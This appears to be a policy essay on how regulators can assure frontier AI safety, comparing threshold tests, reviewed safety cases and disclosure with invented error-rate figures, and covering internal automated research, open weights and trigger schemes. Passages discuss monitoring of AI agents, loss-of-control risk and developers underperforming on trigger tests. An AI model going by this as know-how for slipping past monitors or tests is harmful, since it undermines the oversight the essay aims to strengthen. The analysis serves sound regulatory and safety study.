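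A regulator can test its reviewers by giving them safety cases with planted flaws. If they accept 3 out of 20 flawed cases, or 15%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38% because the sample is so small. If they accept the same proportion of 40 cases, the top of that range falls to about 30%. A simpler check is to give the same safety case to two reviewers separately and compare their answers. Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation what needs to change* reports that inspectors who assess the same industrial installation at different times reach different conclusions. It also puts the length of offshore safety cases at 400 to 800 pages, so reviewers need time as well as skill if a safety case is not to become what Haddon-Cave called "decorative 'shelf-ware'".

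In a footnote, Buhl and colleagues say that a regulator's capacity doesn't clearly favour either safety cases or rules, because rules take more capacity to write and safety cases take more to assess. This seems too even-handed for frontier AI at present. A regulator can borrow ten experts for six months to write a rule, but it needs good reviewers for every safety case it receives. A shortage of reviewers therefore counts against relying on safety cases.

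The same footnote is more convincing about developers' interests. A company that wants to evade a regulation's purpose can look for gaps in a rule or write a persuasive safety case for a dangerous system. It is hard to say which is easier, and Schuett and colleagues are also unsure. When a developer has a lot to lose, the decision-maker should worry less about the form of assurance and more about who runs the tests and picks the reviewers. Developers also know better than anyone what a safeguard would cost them, so a regulator shouldn't rely on their word that one is too expensive.

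A company can withdraw an online model within hours, but that may not undo the harm, because anyone who has already obtained a workable plan for a weapon will keep it. A safety case can also be out of date by the time it is finished. If it takes six months to write, as Anthropic's pilot sabotage report did, it could describe a model the company has already replaced.

These conditions often conflict. It makes sense to start with the power to act, because no document can protect anyone if nobody will respond to it. The decision-maker should name the person who will respond, set a deadline and decide what happens if that person says nothing. Next is whether the decision can be reversed, which determines how much confidence it needs. The reviewers' ability then determines whether a safety case can provide that confidence.

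### One release decision in numbers

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being unsafe to release. All the figures in this example are invented, and nobody has measured how often reviewers of AI safety cases make mistakes.

A threshold test clears 30% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones. When a safety case is reviewed well, reviewers accept 15% of unsafe models and 95% of safe ones, while weak reviewers accept 80% of unsafe models and 95% of safe ones. Disclosure leads the public, customers or staff to stop 18% of unsafe releases and no safe ones. Out of 1,000 such decisions, 100 would concern unsafe models and 900 safe ones.

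| Form of assurance | Unsafe models released | Safe models blocked | Share of released models that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold test | 30 | 90 | 3.6% |
| Safety case, strong review | 15 | 45 | 1.7% |
| Safety case, weak review | 80 | 45 | 8.6% |
| Disclosure | 82 | 0 | 8.4% |

The quality of the review matters more than the choice between a threshold and a safety case. With strong reviewers, the share of unsafe models among those that get through is half as large under a safety case as under the threshold test, but with weak reviewers it is more than twice as large. That is slightly worse than disclosure, because weak review stops two more unsafe models than disclosure but also blocks 45 safe ones.

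If *p* is the starting chance that the model is unsafe, *u* the share of unsafe models that get through and *s* the share of safe models that do, the odds that a released model is unsafe are

*p*/(1 − *p*) × *u*/*s*

The starting chance affects every form equally, so only *u* and *s* can change how the forms rank. People therefore can't settle which form is best by arguing about how dangerous models are in general.

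| Change to the example | Result | Effect on the order |
|---|---|---|
| The starting chance falls to 1% | Between 0.2% (strong review) and 0.8% (weak review and disclosure) | None |
| The starting chance rises to 30% | Between 6.3% (strong review) and 26.5% (weak review) | None |
| The reviewers accept 32% of unsafe models | 3.6% for the safety case | It only matches the threshold test |
| Developers train for the test, so it clears 75% of unsafe models | 8.5% for the threshold test | It falls just behind disclosure |
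| Disclosure stops 70% of unsafe releases | 3.2% for disclosure | It overtakes the threshold test |

On the figures in the third row, safety cases are better than the threshold only if reviewers accept fewer than about 32% of unsafe models, which gives a regulator a target. The regulator whose reviewers accepted 3 out of 20 planted failures couldn't be sure they met this target, but the one whose reviewers accepted 6 out of 40 could be fairly confident.

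The situation in the last row is hard to imagine for dangerous capabilities. Customers would have to refuse a model because it might help somebody else commit a crime, or staff would have to persuade their employer to give up a launch. The assumption that disclosure never stops a safe release is also too favourable to disclosure, because alarming headlines can make a harmless product fail.

The choice also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Strong review lets through 67 fewer unsafe models than disclosure but blocks 45 more safe ones. Leaving aside the cost of the review, it is the better choice if releasing an unsafe model is more than about two-thirds as bad as blocking a safe one. That is plainly true of a model that could help cause a pandemic, but may not be true of one whose worst fault is rude answers. Weak review is better than disclosure only if an unsafe release is more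 than about 22 times as bad as a wrongly blocked one, and even then the decision-maker must not be reassured by the approval.

Whether any of these percentages is low enough depends on the risk limit for the decision. Suppose an unsafe model, once released, has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people. After strong review, the yearly risk from a released model is 1.7% of that, or about one in 58,000. If the limit is one in 50,000, only the safety case with strong review meets it. If the limit is one in 10,000, the developer could release the model without any check.

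Even strong review leaves a risk about 170 times the limit of one in ten million in Buhl and colleagues' sketch. A decision-maker who holds to that limit needs a model that is safer to begin with, or a setting that makes the harm much less likely, such as one where only a few vetted users have access, because choosing a better form of assurance won't reduce the risk enough.

### A routine update and a model near a biological threshold

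Suppose a developer wants to replace an online model with a slightly improved version that has the same filters. A rule works best here because the developer has already assessed the older version, can restore it within hours if something goes wrong, and will make many such changes. The rule could require the developer to run a fixed set of dangerous-capability tests and repeat known attacks on the filters. If the results stay within set limits, the developer can release the update and publish the results.

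Like a safety case, the rule also needs a limit on how large a change it can cover. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposes requiring developers to publish a new system card only when a model is materially more capable in a dangerous area than any they have deployed before, or has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. This would avoid a long document for each small change, but "materially" needs a numerical threshold, or the developer will decide what it means.

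Small changes also add up. If each update may score up to 3% higher than the one before, ten updates can raise the score by 34% without any of them breaking the rule. The developer should therefore compare each update with the last model that had a full assessment, not with its immediate predecessor.

A model near a biological threshold needs stronger assurance. Experts understand the hazard in outline but disagree about how much help a novice would need, and nobody can measure the outcome. The developer may lose a great deal of revenue by waiting. Few models will reach this point in a year, so reviewing each one carefully is manageable. These conditions favour a safety case that independent reviewers assess before release, with somebody able to reject it. If the tests are ambiguous, the developer should have to treat the model as having crossed the threshold, as Anthropic did with Mythos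 5.1.

That advice depends on having able reviewers. A regulator without them would do better to set a cautious threshold and specify how well the filters must perform. It could also allow release only to vetted users until a proper review is possible. These restrictions will block some safe models that scientists could have used, but in the example above, weak review lets through 80 unsafe models while the threshold test lets through 30. The regulator should still ask for the safety case so that its staff can learn to judge one, but it shouldn't yet treat approval as a reason to relax the rule.

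### Automated research inside the company

A company that uses a model to carry out its own AI research may never release that model, so there is no launch at which someone can demand a document. The model's tools and permissions can change every week. Customers can't respond to bad news about a model they have never seen. The company can switch the model off, but it can't easily remove the model's influence from the systems it helped build.

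A single safety case is a poor fit for a company and technology that change so often. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies three methods that analyse an organisation and its technology together, and finds problems that examining the model alone would not have revealed. It argues that a one-off assessment can miss some loss-of-control risks, and that regulators need continuing data on how the company operates. The methods still need work. One assumes that technology behaves consistently, and the researchers had to drop that assumption for AI agents.

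The same paper proposes two levels of disclosure. The public would see summary or redacted indicators, and a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute, would get the full operational data in confidence. This arrangement suits internal research, much of which a company can't safely publish. For example, the auditor could track how much work AI agents do without human approval and how often monitoring fails to cover them.

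In a workable arrangement, the company would notify the regulator on the day it first gives a model large-scale research work. It would already have a safety case for that use, and would update it whenever it gave the model new permissions. The auditor would monitor the data between updates but could not intervene, so the regulator would need the power to order the company to restrict the model's access or switch it off.

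When to start requiring full risk reports is debatable. In his proposal for Redwood Research, Greenblatt is sympathetic to starting once AI can make algorithmic progress about 1.5 times as fast, or could reasonably fill some entry-level technical jobs. He is also sympathetic to starting as soon as a developer can't confidently rule out catastrophe, which he thought was already true of every frontier company. For internal use, the earlier start is better because measurements of research speed come late, and Anthropic and METR found it hard to agree on whether Anthropic's speedup was above or below a factor of two.

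Reports would also have to become more frequent as research sped up. If AI progress runs at twice its ordinary pace, the six months between reports contain a year's worth of ordinary progress. In its framework, Anthropic asks for a report every six months at first and concedes that more frequent reports may be needed.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Because users can remove the safeguards from published weights, the case for publishing them can't rely on filters or monitoring. The developer has to argue either that the model can't give anyone enough help to cause serious harm, even after a skilled person has tried to make it more dangerous, or that something outside the developer's control, such as checks on DNA orders, will prevent the harm. The argument also has to hold for years, as people build better tools around the model.

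This decision requires approval before release, with more than one check. If the model must pass both the threshold test and the strong review from the earlier example, and their errors are independent, only 0.6% of released models will be unsafe. But if every unsafe model that fools the reviewers also passes the test, perhaps because the reviewers relied on the same test, the figure is 1.9%. That is slightly worse than with strong review alone, because the test blocks some of the safe models that pass review and none of the unsafe ones.

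A period of online release can also help. If six months of supervised use exposes half the unsafe models that got past strong review, the share falls from 1.7% to about 0.9%. But ordinary users of a filtered model won't discover what it can do without its filters, so the developer would have to give outside experts a copy with the safeguards removed and pay them to train it for harmful tasks. The developer could publish their findings a few months before the weights, while objections could still change the decision.

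A developer may reply that similar weights are already public, so releasing its own adds little danger. If that is true, refusing permission achieves little. But if each developer compares its model with the most recent release, a series of small steps can lead to the release of weights that nobody would have approved in a single step. A regulator can avoid this by comparing each model with a fixed baseline, as with routine updates.

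Blocking the release of a model's weights harms independent researchers, who use them to study models, and small companies, which use them to avoid depending on a few large suppliers. For a model far below every dangerous capability, a simple test with a wide margin should be enough to support release. The case for waiting grows stronger as a model gets closer to a dangerous capability, because a developer can publish weights later but can't take them back. A national regulator can control only the companies under its jurisdiction, so some dangerous weights may be released anyway.

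### A threshold that triggers a published and reviewed safety case

Many proposals combine the forms by using a cheap test to decide which models need an expensive review. When a model is reviewed, the developer publishes its safety case and the review so that outsiders can criticise both. In the earlier example, this approach would send models that fail the threshold test to the strong reviewers instead of barring them from sale, while models that pass would be released without review.

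| Arrangement, per 1,000 decisions | Safety cases to review | Safe models blocked | Share of released models that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold test alone | 0 | 90 | 3.6% |
| Strong review of every model | 1,000 | 45 | 1.7% |
| Test triggers strong review | 160 | About 5 | 4.3% |
| Lower threshold triggers strong review | 545 | About 23 | 2.1% |
| Lower threshold, overloaded reviewers | 545 | About 23 | 4.7% |

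With the original threshold, the combination blocks hardly any safe models and saves most of the cost of review. But it lets through a larger share of unsafe models than banning every model that fails the test, because reviewers approve some of the unsafe models that fail. About three-quarters of the unsafe models released passed the test and so were never reviewed.

The fourth row shows the effect of lowering the threshold, assuming that this sends 95% of unsafe models and half of the safe ones to review. The share falls to 2.1%, but the reviewers' work more than triples. If the extra work leads them to accept 40% of unsafe models instead of 15%, the share rises to 4.7%, which is higher than under the original threshold. On these figures, lowering the threshold helps only if the reviewers still accept fewer than about 37% of unsafe models, so a regulator should hire reviewers before lowering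 it.

Outside critics can catch some of what the reviewers miss if the report is published. If they stop 18% of the unsafe models that remain with the lower threshold and strong review, the share falls from 2.1% to 1.8%. But they will add nothing if the developer has redacted the passage that would have alerted them. Greenblatt suggests letting several outside groups with different views read a nearly unredacted report. To show it is serious, a group might put down a large deposit or collect signatures, and its members might promise not to take money from an AI company for five years. Groups with different outlooks are less likely to share a blind spot, though each extra reader makes a leak more likely.

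The trigger can fail. If the developer runs the test and puts too little effort into it, a dangerous model can score below the threshold, and nobody outside the company will see a safety case. The regulator can reduce this risk by testing a random sample of the models that score below it. The regulator also has to be able to replace the test. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends that policymakers be able to replace the measure a threshold uses as well as change its value.

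Turning accepted safety cases into rules, as Buhl and colleagues suggest, would free reviewers to concentrate on the newest models. This could go wrong if the regulator copied a safeguard but left out the conditions that made it work. A filter that was good enough for a chatbot might not be good enough for an agent that had the same test scores but could also use a laboratory's ordering system. The rule should therefore state the setting in which it applies and require a full safety case anywhere else.

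The last weak point is the link between a review and the power to act on it. Anthropic's framework would have an independent evaluator publish a review of each developer's latest risk report, and suggests several ways to let a government agency block or deter unsafe models. In one version, the agency can act only on a short list of violations, including missing documents, an evaluator who was unqualified or had too little access, and a finding that the models pose a significant risk of catastrophe. If an evaluator with good access concludes that the evidence doesn't show whether the model is safe, the agency seems to have no grounds to act. Legislators could fix this by adding a violation for cases in which the evaluator can't conclude that the risk is low.
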